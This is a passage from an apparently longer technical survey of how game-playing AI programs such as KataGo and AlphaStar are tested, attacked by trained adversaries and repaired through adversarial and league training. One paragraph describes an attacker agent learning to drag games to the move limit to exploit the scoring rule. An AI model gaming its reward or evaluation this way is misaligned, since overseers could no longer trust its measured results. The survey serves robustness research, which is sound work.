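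The training code also differed from its description, which implied that a batch of moves with poor results would receive a negative weight, making those moves less likely. But all 1,400 updates logged for the seven later pairs had a positive overall weight. The players were learning to imitate a scripted teacher's moves, some more strongly than others, so comparing their win rates could not show how well they learned from their own games.

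Scripts did the counting and replaying, but people formed the hypotheses and decided what counted as a correct answer. Those decisions can be wrong. For example, the original labels for good and bad defensive moves contained errors that people found when they reviewed individual cases. Luan and colleagues describe their procedure as guided by people, and they have not measured how many faults it misses or how much time it saves.

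### Searching for further failures

A diagnosis based on one lost game, or on 20 games that share a board, is weak evidence of how far a fault extends. Search-based testing automatically looks for more situations in which a program fails. It uses ideas from software testing, where the inputs most likely to expose a bug are often at the edge of what a program can handle.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to agents that play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The method starts with a search program that plays without the agent. It tries actions until Mario dies, then backs up and tries others until it finds a way through the level. The places just before a dead end are the boundary states. Mario can still survive there, but at least one action can lead to a situation where death is certain. These states resemble the last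 winnable positions that the expert marked by hand in Go.

If actions have random results, the search must repeat each one often enough to see the rare outcomes. Observing an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c takes log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) repetitions. For an outcome with a 10% chance, 90% confidence takes 22 repetitions.

The testers then put each trained agent into each boundary state, let it play 40 steps, and repeated this ten times. The agent with the most actions to choose from failed about 38% of these tests, while an agent that could only run and jump quickly to the right failed 10%. The first agent failed least often at the early boundary states, which it had visited most in training.

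The testers also started the agent slightly before or after each boundary state, which exposed failures at two places where the exact boundary state had revealed none. Testing a repair only on the position from the lost game could miss failures in the same way. The results also suggest that the reward's penalty for losing a life may have been too small to make the weaker agent play safely.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from the agent's own games instead. Their tool, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. Each candidate is an episode, meaning a sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. STARLA favours episodes in which:

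- the total reward is low;
- a separate model, trained on earlier episodes, predicts a failure;
- the agent barely prefers its chosen action to the next best one.

STARLA creates a new episode by cutting two existing ones at similar situations and joining the pieces, or by changing a single step in an existing episode. It treats situations s and t as similar if ⌈Q(s, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(t, a)/d⌉ for every action a. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in situation s, the brackets mean rounding up, and a larger d makes the comparison coarser. The agent might never play a joined episode itself, so the episode counts as executable only if the agent would choose the same actions from the same start.

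Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing did with the same number of episodes. They also used the results to extract rules describing when the agent fails, which are closer to a diagnosis than a list of failures is.

STARLA would probably work poorly on KataGo's weakness with rings, because it uses the agent's own estimates to decide which situations are alike. KataGo can rate a doomed ring as highly as a safe group, so STARLA could treat the two as similar, and its rules would then fail to separate them. Searching for moves where KataGo is uncertain might not help either, since it usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% as the trap closes. A trained attacker avoids this problem because it learns from the games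 it actually wins, regardless of KataGo's estimates.

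## Retraining on the exploited positions

The most direct repair is to train the network on what self-play left out. Developers collect positions in which the exploit is under way and start some of the program's training games from them, a method known as positional adversarial training. OpenAI did much the same in Dota when it added the early magic wand to its bot's training games. KataGo's developers have used the method against a difficult opening and then against the cyclic attack. Researchers have attacked the repaired networks three times since.

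### How the repair works

The repair changes where some of the training games start and leaves the rest of the procedure alone:

1. Developers collect positions from lost games or players' reports, or write them by hand.
2. The program starts a share of its self-play games from these positions and plays both sides to the end.
3. Training continues as before, with these games included.
4. The remaining games start in the ordinary way, so that the network keeps its general strength.

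These games should teach the network most when they start with the trap nearly complete, because the search then finds the capture for the attacking side and the result contradicts the network's estimate. Once the network judges such late positions correctly, the search can rely on it a few moves earlier, and the correction can spread backwards through the game. If every game started too early in the trap, both sides might overlook the capture, since they still share the same misjudgement, and the result would confirm the error.

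Self-play can miss a good move, even when it starts from the right position, if the network gives that move a very low probability. KataGo's developers address this with "hint" positions, where training forces the search to look more deeply at a particular move that may be unexpectedly good.

The developers also have to choose how many games to devote to the special positions. Wu, KataGo's developer, once devoted an extreme share to problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. In this whole-board problem, one player can capture a huge group on the next move but would lose a larger fight by doing so too soon. Programs trained on normal games misjudge it badly. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, describes a run that played about 70% of its games from the problem's positions and 30% from ordinary ones. According to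 Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the first run lasted a week, and about halfway through it the program began to find moves that Wu had not seen in any human analysis.

A network of this kind can learn a very strange position if its training concentrates on that position. But the example involved a single problem, and a program that has to play every kind of game cannot devote 70% of its training to one weakness.

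### The flying dagger

Mi Yuting's flying dagger is a corner opening with so many long variations that Go programs used to misplay it. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the notes to a set of trial networks, describes training in which 5% to 10% of the data came from human games and other outside sources. The developers used this material only for starting positions and hints, and KataGo still played all the moves it learned from.

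The notes say the new networks should handle the opening significantly better, though perhaps not perfectly, and give no measurements. They also say the new networks might be slightly weaker against earlier KataGo networks, perhaps because they had to learn many shapes that seldom come up when KataGo plays itself. The developers hoped that better results against other opponents would make up for this, but had not tested it.

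The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, which learned only from self-play, offers a rough comparison. It lost a game to the professional Ryan Li in which the flying dagger came up, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for the research on KataGo's exploits, reports that it won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid the pattern. The weakness seems to return when nobody supplies the positions, though one game is weak evidence and that network was weaker than KataGo in general.

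By 2021 players' reports had become another source of positions. In the forum thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021), a player posted a game in which KataGo had misread a ladder, and someone replied, promising to see whether the position could be "a useful training sample".

### The repair of the cyclic attack

KataGo's developers began retraining on rings of stones in the same way in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues report that at first 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the original attacker's strategy. Go players then found other arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added those too, which brought the share to a few tenths of a percent. That is far below the share of outside data in the flying dagger training. But KataGo's volunteers generated about 400,000 games a week in 2026, so 0.3% would still be about 1,200 games a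 week.

Retraining made KataGo much better at beating the original attacker, which had won all 1,000 games against the unrepaired network playing without search. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the same website, reports that the network of May 2023, after five months of the new training, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against this attacker, again without search. The 118 losses are odd because the attacker plays at the level of a human novice. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to it.

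Nobody has cleanly measured how much ordinary strength, if any, KataGo lost by training on the cyclic positions, because nobody trained a second KataGo without them for comparison. The main run kept producing stronger networks, so the positions did not stop its progress. They were used in only a small share of games, so a large loss seems unlikely.

### New attackers against the repaired networks

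Beating the old attacker is an easy test, because that attacker cannot respond to the repair. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, therefore let attackers continue training against the repaired networks. They started from existing attackers, which saved much of the original cost:

| KataGo network | New attack | Further training, in GPU-days | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
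| May 2023 | Ring at the side of the board | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 1,697 | 91% at 512 visits |
| December 2023 | Ring around one particular shape | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Large oblong ring | 293 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

The attack on the May 2023 network was a small variation on the old one. The ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. (The figure for 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games.)

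The ring attack on the December 2023 network was more specialised, and the attacker ended up building almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. KataGo's developers kept releasing new networks while this attacker trained, and the researchers regularly switched it to training against the latest one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had closed off many other ways to win and pushed the attacker into a narrow one.

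Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten an unrepaired KataGo in 14 of 15 games, needed more than 20 attempts to make this attack work by hand. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, describes the game he finally won against KataGo at 512 visits. In his failed attempts, KataGo had responded to the danger in time, so he made its last chance to save the ring coincide with a threat to some stones attached to the ring. KataGo played elsewhere and lost those stones. It could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere again.

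Instead of a ring, the gift attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a stone to one already in danger, and the attacker captures both. KataGo would normally take one stone back at once, but that would restore the position from before it added the stone, so the rule forbids it. The attacker uses the extra move to make a second eye and save a group that should have been dead.

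In one such game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning had reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. The same offer at move 344 brought a dead group back to life, and another offer at move 366 decided the game.

The researchers started this attacker from a very early version of the original one, before it had learned to use rings, because they wanted it to look for something new. It also learned to exploit the move limit in training games. The researchers scored unfinished games by the stones on the board, and the attacker dragged games out until, at one stage, 59% of them reached the limit. Counting these games as losses reduced the figure to 22%, and scoring them below the heaviest possible ordinary defeat reduced it to zero.

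The gift attack is less dangerous in practice than the ring attacks because more search soon defeats it. Pelrine could copy it only when KataGo used a single visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits, KataGo never offered him the stones.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both December attackers to the training games. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The networks learned these positions faster than the first set.

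Tseng and colleagues trained the last attacker in the table. It builds a larger ring than its predecessors and wins more than half of its games even when KataGo uses 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising, but they stopped the run because training against a deeper search had come to require a lot of compute. The attacker also beats older networks, including the one from December 2023, so the February repair did not create the weakness. Older networks also evaluate the gift positions incorrectly. Both faults had apparently been present all along but went unnoticed because another was easier to exploit.

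Was the repair worth making? Against the unrepaired KataGo, the original attacker won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. None of the later attackers does that well, and people need more skill and patience than before. (Not always much more. Pelrine learned the large ring well enough to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after only two failures.)

The attacker used much less compute than KataGo, though. The last attack took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 that had gone into the May 2024 network. Including the 3,378 GPU-days behind the attacker it started from brings the total to 9% of KataGo's. The drop from 1,098 to 293 GPU-days doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues attribute the higher figure to a needlessly long training schedule and bad luck in the kind of attack it found.

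### Why the examples do not add up to the concept

After more than a year of training on examples of ring-shaped groups, KataGo still lost to an attack that used a larger ring. A person who has lost one such group learns to watch for rings of any size, anywhere on the board.

Wu's explanation is that "a ring of stones" covers an enormous number of different fights. In the discussion below *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, he lists some of the ways they differ. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided. Each group has its own number of liberties, and some of those take extra moves to fill. There may also be a ring inside the ring, and every combination of these features can need a different answer.

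Ordinary fights between surrounded groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. Training on those fights does not seem to carry over well enough to rings. An attacker needs only one combination that works, and once it has found one, training does little to reward finding others. Each attacker therefore exposes one or two weaknesses, more or less at random. Adding its positions to the training data fixes those weaknesses but not the others.

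Some of the network's difficulty probably comes from rules of thumb that are nearly always right. In the interview, Wu gives the example of telling a real eye from a false eye, which the opponent can eventually destroy. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a group that forms a loop can live with two eyes that both look false by this rule, a shape Go players call the two-headed dragon. People also get this wrong at first, but usually understand it once somebody explains it.

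Training can reduce the error on ring positions in more than one way. The network could learn a correct method of counting liberties, which would have to keep track of the points it had already counted. Wu has argued, in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that this takes more memory than the faulty method. Or the network could keep the faulty method and learn corrections for the shapes it has seen. Training rewards both equally if the network gets the training examples right. Learning corrections would produce roughly what the attackers found, which is that old traps failed but new shapes worked. Nobody has yet shown, by examining the network's internals, that this is what happened.

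A commenter in the same discussion predicted a worse outcome, in which a network that cannot represent rings in general might learn to guard against them in one corner, lose to them in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. The move from the corner to the side in 2023 looks a little like this. But the May 2024 network did well against both December attackers at once, so the corrections seem to accumulate. This is an advantage over the repair in rock-paper-scissors, which only exchanged one weakness for another.

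It is still unclear whether the corrections can accumulate fast enough. Tseng and colleagues note that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. Wu is more doubtful. He expects more examples to fix most positions, but thinks the network will always fail in some configuration with a large enough ring and the right mix of liberties and eyes. The results up to 2024 fit his view better, but they come from only three rounds of attack in about a year, not a large collection.

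### KataGo in 2026

KataGo now uses newer networks than the ones in those tests. Its developers released the first of a new series of larger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues kept to the older size because attacking the new one would have meant rewriting part of their software. KataGo gained official support for transformers in July 2026, and according to its training site, self-play began switching to them in late August. By the autumn, the strongest network on the site was a transformer.

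Tseng and colleagues did not run their attackers against any of these networks, so we can't infer from their win rates how the current ones would fare. The new design is unlikely to solve the problem on its own, since their transformer had the same weakness. They also cite a network mixing convolutions with transformer layers that handled ring positions better than an ordinary convolutional network of similar size but still got some wrong. But those experiments used much smaller training runs than KataGo's, and their transformer had never trained on hand-made ring positions.

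KataGo's rising ratings don't settle the matter either, because the site calculates them from games between KataGo networks, which may all share the weakness.

Wu said in his interview with Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network truly reliable in them. A human player who tries last year's ring attack on a current network will therefore probably lose, but somebody who trains a new attacker against that network may well win. Only that experiment would show how much training a successful attack now takes.

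### Automating the repair

KataGo's repair still depends on people, who write the positions, notice new failures and decide when to add more. Search-based testing could take over some of this work. The boundary states that Tappler, Cano and colleagues found in *Super Mario Bros.*, where one wrong action leads to certain death, would be natural starting positions for further training. In 2024, Tappler and others used fuzz testing, which runs a system on large numbers of automatically varied inputs, to repair policies. They used it to produce demonstrations of safe behaviour in situations where a policy had failed, then trained the policy on those demonstrations.

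Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, automated the whole loop for robots and other control systems. Their method keeps one collection of situations in which the policy fails and another of candidate repairs, and it updates them in turn. It draws the candidates at random, and the probability of drawing a policy with weights θ is proportional to

p₀(θ; θ₀) · exp( −(1/n) · Σ [J(θ, φᵢ) − J*]₊ )

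The terms mean the following:

- θ₀ stands for the weights of the original policy. The factor p₀(θ; θ₀) is largest for weights close to these and shrinks with distance, so it favours small changes.
- φ₁ to φₙ are the n situations in the current collection of failures. For a self-driving car, one of them might describe how the other cars behave.
- J(θ, φᵢ) is the cost of using the policy in situation φᵢ, for example because it hits something. J* is the cost at which the result counts as a failure.
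- The brackets [ ]₊ leave a positive number as it is and flatten negative ones, which never go below −1. A policy therefore gains a lot by avoiding a failure and little by doing much better than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the collection contains two situations. Policy A has costs of 1 and 3, so it exceeds the threshold by 1 on average and its exponential factor is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Policy B has a cost of 1 in both situations, so its factor is 1. But if B's weights are so much further from the original that its p₀ is only a quarter of A's, B's total is 0.25 against A's 0.37. The method would then draw A more often, although A still fails in one situation. A p₀ that decreased more slowly with distance would reverse this.

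With a bell-shaped p₀, the most probable policy minimises the average excess cost plus a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights. Finding it amounts to ordinary retraining on the failures with that penalty added. Dawson and colleagues drew several policies at random instead of looking only for the most probable one, and found that this variety led to better repairs.

After each round of repairs, the method samples new failures against the repaired policies, because these may no longer fail in the old situations. It favours situations that are likely to occur and have severe consequences. Early rounds give little weight to severity and stay close to everyday situations, and later rounds move towards rarer and more severe ones. KataGo's developers did something similar by hand when they added the gift and ring positions in February 2024.

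Dawson and colleagues tried the method in 12 simulated environments, including drones flying in formation, power grids and robot arms. They measured how often each repaired policy failed in 1,000 random situations. The method has two versions, one for simulators that can calculate how a small change in the weights would change the cost and one for simulators that can't. In the tasks without cameras, each version produced fewer failures than earlier methods of the same type. They also transferred one repaired policy to a real one-tenth-scale car, which then failed about a fifth as often as before in 20 random situations.

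A repaired policy also needs to be tested on ordinary performance. In one simulation, a car had to overtake two other vehicles on a highway, and the repaired policy had fewer accidents partly because it avoided a risky overtaking manoeuvre. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the owner wanted the car to overtake.

For a game-playing program, φ could be a starting position and J could measure how badly the program loses from it. But the method was designed for failures that arise by chance, and it gives more weight to likely ones. The cyclic attack works because rings almost never arise by chance, yet an opponent can build one on purpose. Random test situations would miss such a rare failure too. Keeping the weights close to the original also offers less protection than it seems to, since changing a single weight was enough to change the policy of Crayton's tiny networks. To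 use the method in Go, developers would have to replace its random failures with those a determined opponent would choose, which means training an attacker in every round.

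## Training against a series of new attackers

In iterated adversarial training, developers train an attacker against the current program, train the program to beat that attacker, train another attacker against the result, and so on. They don't have to write positions by hand or wait for players to report a new trick. Each round should leave fewer weaknesses, until finding another becomes impractical. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds on KataGo, but the last attacker still won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits.

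### One round of the loop

Tseng and colleagues started with the original cyclic attacker and a KataGo network from June 2022, before KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. Each round then had four steps:

1. Freeze the attacker and continue training the defender. The defender plays 18% of its games against the frozen attacker and 82% against itself.
2. Stop when the defender's win rate against the attacker levels off. Keep a version from a stretch of training in which that win rate was high and steady.
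3. Freeze the defender and continue training the attacker against it. The defender begins with little search, and its visits double each time the attacker wins about 75% of the games.
4. Stop when the attacker wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up the compute set aside for the round. Then return to step 1.

The researchers chose the 18% share of games against the attacker after trial runs. When self-play supplied 80% of the training data or less, the network often lost a lot of its strength in ordinary play. At 95% or more, it learned to beat the attacker more slowly. They settled on 90%. Self-play can supply that much of the data with only 82% of the games because the network learns from both sides' moves in self-play, but only from its own moves against the attacker: (0.82 × 2) / (0.82 × 2 + 0.18) ≈ 0.90.

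The rule for stopping the attacker was looser in practice. In the first four rounds, the attacker practised against half-trained versions of the defender before facing the finished one. The fourth-round attacker won only 3% of its games against the finished defender at 64 visits and showed no sign of improving. Starting against the finished defender at 4 visits worked better, and the researchers suspect that skipping the half-trained defender would have saved 420 GPU-days. From the sixth round on, they no longer expected attackers to reach high visit counts and mostly trained each one for a fixed number of steps.

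### Nine rounds against KataGo

With 256 visits, every defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, though it rarely reached 100%. The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total, about 1% of the compute used to train the starting network. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as the defences.

The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 won few games once the defender used 16 visits or more, so a developer who had stopped at one of those rounds might have thought the program was secure. But the ninth attacker also beat the defenders from those three rounds, even when they used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck refining the first tactic that worked a little.

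They also trained two attackers outside the loop, without access to the earlier defenders. One started from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use rings, and the other started from the finished version. Each attacker's compute figure includes the compute used to train the version it started from.

| Attacker | Compute, in GPU-days | Share of the final defender's compute | Win rate against the final defender |
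|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the loop | 7,337 | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Outside the loop, early start | 1,401 | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Outside the loop, late start | 2,434 | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The loop did make the defender harder for outsiders to beat. An outsider with a moderate budget could beat it at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but hardly ever at 4,096, where the original attacker had won 97% of its games against the unrepaired network. The ninth attacker's results show that winning tactics against deep search still exist and that the outsiders had not found them.

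With longer training, the attacker might have found exploits that it missed. The original attacker also stopped improving for a while before it succeeded, so a flat training curve is weak evidence that an attacker has reached its limit.

The repair also made the defender somewhat weaker in ordinary play, though it was still far stronger than any human. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the network from before the loop won 66% of its games against the final defender, a difference of about 107 Elo points.

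### The same trick in different shapes

Every attacker in the loop won by capturing a ring, but the details changed over the rounds. The first attacker put a small living group inside the ring and led the defender to make an eye. The second used a very large inside group. In rounds 4 to 6, the attacker claimed its own territory and let the defender invade it, so that the invading stones cut off a small group and closed the ring around it. The seventh and eighth attackers built inside groups containing kos, fights in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The ninth also did this at first, then switched to a tiny diamond of stones.

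The outsider with the early start found a more elaborate version, in which it got the defender to build a long ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is a normally reliable shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap. If the opponent plays in the gap, the owner plays the other point in it and stays connected. The attacker surrounded the ring, left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and then threatened to split a joint. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing one of those stones. Instead it connected the joint, which filled the ring's last liberty, and lost the whole ring on the next move.

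The other outsider began its games by passing several times. White receives bonus points for moving second, so when this attacker played Black, the defender could have won immediately by passing too. One of KataGo's settings prevented this. Tseng and colleagues expect that without the setting, the attacker would have found some other ring attack.

The differences between these attacks hardly matter to a person, who can usually stop any of them by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. After losing to ring attacks in nine rounds of training, the network still had not learned a defense that general.

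### A different kind of network

The convolutional design might prevent the network from learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, which also misjudged rings. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days, increasing its size from 4 layers to 8 and then 16. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it played just below the level of the best humans. With more search, it reached ninth place on the KGS server and beat the seventh-dan professional Yilun Yang.

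The original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It usually took the centre of the board, let the transformer surround it there, and filled most of the remaining space. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which the transformer captured the group inside its ring at move 255. The attacker then moved back into the space, built a second group there, and captured the ring at move 335.

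The transformer's misjudgement depended on the closed ring as much as KataGo's did. In one 11×11 position that Black should win, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered this to 1.7%. The attacker trained against the transformer also beat a small convolutional network that the researchers had trained for comparison, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger.

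The transformer had far less training than KataGo, and its attacker used 2,632 GPU-days in total, more than four times the transformer's compute. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much compute an attacker would need to beat a transformer trained with KataGo's resources.

The transformer also had trouble with the flying dagger opening. In the game it lost to Ryan Li, he started the opening at move 8, and the transformer was well behind by move 61. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from special positions that ordinary games seldom reach, including this opening, but Tseng and colleagues did not have access to those positions.

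### Keeping the old opponents

A defender trained only against the newest attacker may lose the ability to beat older ones. In Go, each defender kept beating the earlier attackers. KataGo trains on a large pool of recent games, which in this case held the defender's games from all nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it helped.

Population methods keep old opponents on purpose. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced a general version, policy-space response oracles, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with a policy that plays at random and adds new ones in three repeated steps, which *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) sets out:

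1. Play the policies against each other and record the average scores in a table. This table is the meta-game, in which choosing a move means choosing a whole policy.
2. Work out how often to use each policy, for example by solving the meta-game for the mixture that no policy in the table can beat.
3. Train a new policy to score as well as possible against that mixture, and add it to the population.

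The third step is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the opponents stay fixed while the new policy trains.

A made-up example shows what the mixture is for. Suppose the population contains an ordinary Go policy, a ring attack that usually beats it, and a cautious policy that defends well against rings but plays slightly worse otherwise. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the table gives each row's average score against each column:

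| | Ordinary | Ring attack | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Ring attack | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Cautious | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0 |

Training only to beat the newest policy, the cautious one, could bring back the ordinary policy, and the ring attack would work again. Lanctot and colleagues treat this approach, iterated best response, as a special case with all the weight on the latest policy. Weighting the three policies equally avoids that, but the cautious policy then averages +0.2, so training might produce another copy of it. The solution of the meta-game is 4/9 ordinary, 1/9 ring attack and 4/9 cautious. Against this mixture, the ordinary policy scores −0.8 × 1/9 + 0.2 × 4/9 = 0, and the other two also score 0, so a new policy can score above 0 only by doing something that none of the three does.

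The mixture is safe only against policies already in the table. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) states that the method considers only the policies that its best responses have found so far. If an exact best response gains nothing, no exploit is left, but *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that exact best responses are feasible only in small games. In Go, developers would have to train approximate best responses, and these can get stuck, as the attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did.

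*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents a method meant to produce more varied attackers in each round. When a mixture has a single best response, small changes to the mixture don't change that response, so training against several similar mixtures tends to produce the same attacker. The method therefore chooses mixtures that are far apart, trains a best response to each, and selects among the results. This could suit Go, where attackers kept returning to rings, but it would take a lot of compute. The attacks in the loop took an average of 568 GPU-days each, so training five candidates per round would take about 2,800 GPU-days.

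### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, using a large population of agents. In the game, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Each plays one of three races, which have different units. Many strategies form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of 12 agents that trained for 44 days. Each agent regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which ended up with almost 900 players. For each race there was one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters:

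| Agent | Opponents | Starts over? |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past copies while it is still losing badly | After every saved copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | After a saved copy, with a 25% chance |

An exploiter saves a copy once it beats all its targets in more than 70% of games, or when it reaches its time limit. When an exploiter starts over, it returns to a network that imitates human games, so the next exploiter can find a different weakness. In the Go loop, each attacker instead continued from the previous one.

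When a main agent plays past players, the league picks each one with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against that player and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 1 and win rates of 100%, 90% and 50% against three players, the agent never plays the first, plays the second in one-sixth of its games, and plays the third in five-sixths. If the league picked opponents evenly, a player using a rare exploit would be one opponent among hundreds, and the agent could raise its average win rate without learning to counter the exploit.

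As training went on, the main exploiters did worse against the main agents, and the main agents improved against test opponents from outside the league. Both results suggest that the main agents became harder to exploit. The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of the human players on StarCraft's public ladder. But AlphaStar played there under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say that these games do not directly measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

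### The game MaNa won

An earlier league had already missed a simple exploit. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that its agents beat the professional MaNa 5–0 in December 2018, after 14 days of league training. DeepMind then trained a new version against the league for seven days. The new version had to move a camera around the map, as people do, whereas the earlier agents saw all the visible parts at once. MaNa beat the new version in a live game in January 2019.

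The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision* describes how MaNa exploited AlphaStar's response to a small attack. AlphaStar was marching on MaNa's base with a much larger army when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. They could do only minor damage, and a few defenders left at home would have stopped him, but AlphaStar turned its entire army around. MaNa flew his units away before the army arrived, waited for it to leave, and repeated the attack. Meanwhile he built an army of Immortals, which, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, eventually overpowered AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers.

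The league was meant to find this kind of failure. DeepMind had presented it partly as an answer to the inventive ways professionals provoke mistakes in StarCraft programs. An exploiter that discovered the trick would have kept winning with it until the main agent learned to leave some defenders behind.

It is less clear what we can infer from the loss about league training in general. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considers three explanations: the agent could not cope with the camera, it had not trained for long enough, or AlphaStar had always had such flaws and MaNa needed a few games to find one. He leans towards the first two. Agents with a similar amount of training had lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa in December. The Escapist columnist Shamus Young doubts that the camera mattered.

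Later games give some support to the third explanation. Korzekwa watched replays from the public ladder in 2019 that players believed to be AlphaStar's. The program sometimes walled itself into its own base, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks, or stuck with a failing plan. Dave Churchill, a researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, similarly thought that even the finished AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen (Garisto, 2019).

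### Whether more rounds would close the gap

Researchers who expect this kind of training to work eventually can argue that if one round of defence takes only about 30 GPU-days, the obstacle is the supply of attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to produce a wide variety of attacks. They also suggest policy-space response oracles, or a method that Perolat and others used in 2022 to approximate unexploitable play in the board game Stratego, whose game tree is far larger than Go's. Such methods might discover the cyclic attack and remove the vulnerability through training, without anybody pointing it out.

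The pessimistic reading is that each defence works against the attacks used to train it and little else. Wu's doubts about training on more examples fit this reading. Tseng and colleagues also say their results suggest that attackers have the advantage, because their attack method beat every defence they tried, often with a small fraction of the defender's compute.

One comparison shows that the defences carry over to some extent. The ring attacker that won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won only 5% against the loop's final defender, which had never trained against it. In the other direction, the loop's ninth attacker won 36% against the December network at the same setting. So nine rounds of varied rings protected against an unfamiliar ring better than a year of training on hand-made positions did. But the defenders stopped improving against the unfamiliar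 attacker after the fourth round, even though the remaining five rounds used more than half of the compute spent on attacks.

The Go results are therefore strong evidence against running more rounds of the same kind. They are weaker evidence against using more varied attackers, because all nine attackers descended from one program that already used rings. AlphaStar's league had far more variety, but people who played it on the ladder had little chance to study one fixed version and attack it repeatedly. A better test would train a Go program against exploiters that regularly start over, and then give an outside attacker a budget of several thousand GPU-days to beat it.

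Tseng and colleagues also propose a defence that keeps learning during an attack. Every attack described here relied on a target that did not change, including the one a single team used to beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. A program that changed after each loss would be harder to beat repeatedly with the same attack, but its developers would have to check every change for new faults.

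## Correcting play without retraining the network

The poker program Libratus played four professionals over 20 days in January 2017. Each night it worked out responses to bets that its strategy did not cover, leaving the rest of the strategy unchanged. Developers can also correct a program by writing a rule that overrides its choice in certain situations, or by adding a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that break a stated rule.

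### How Libratus filled its gaps

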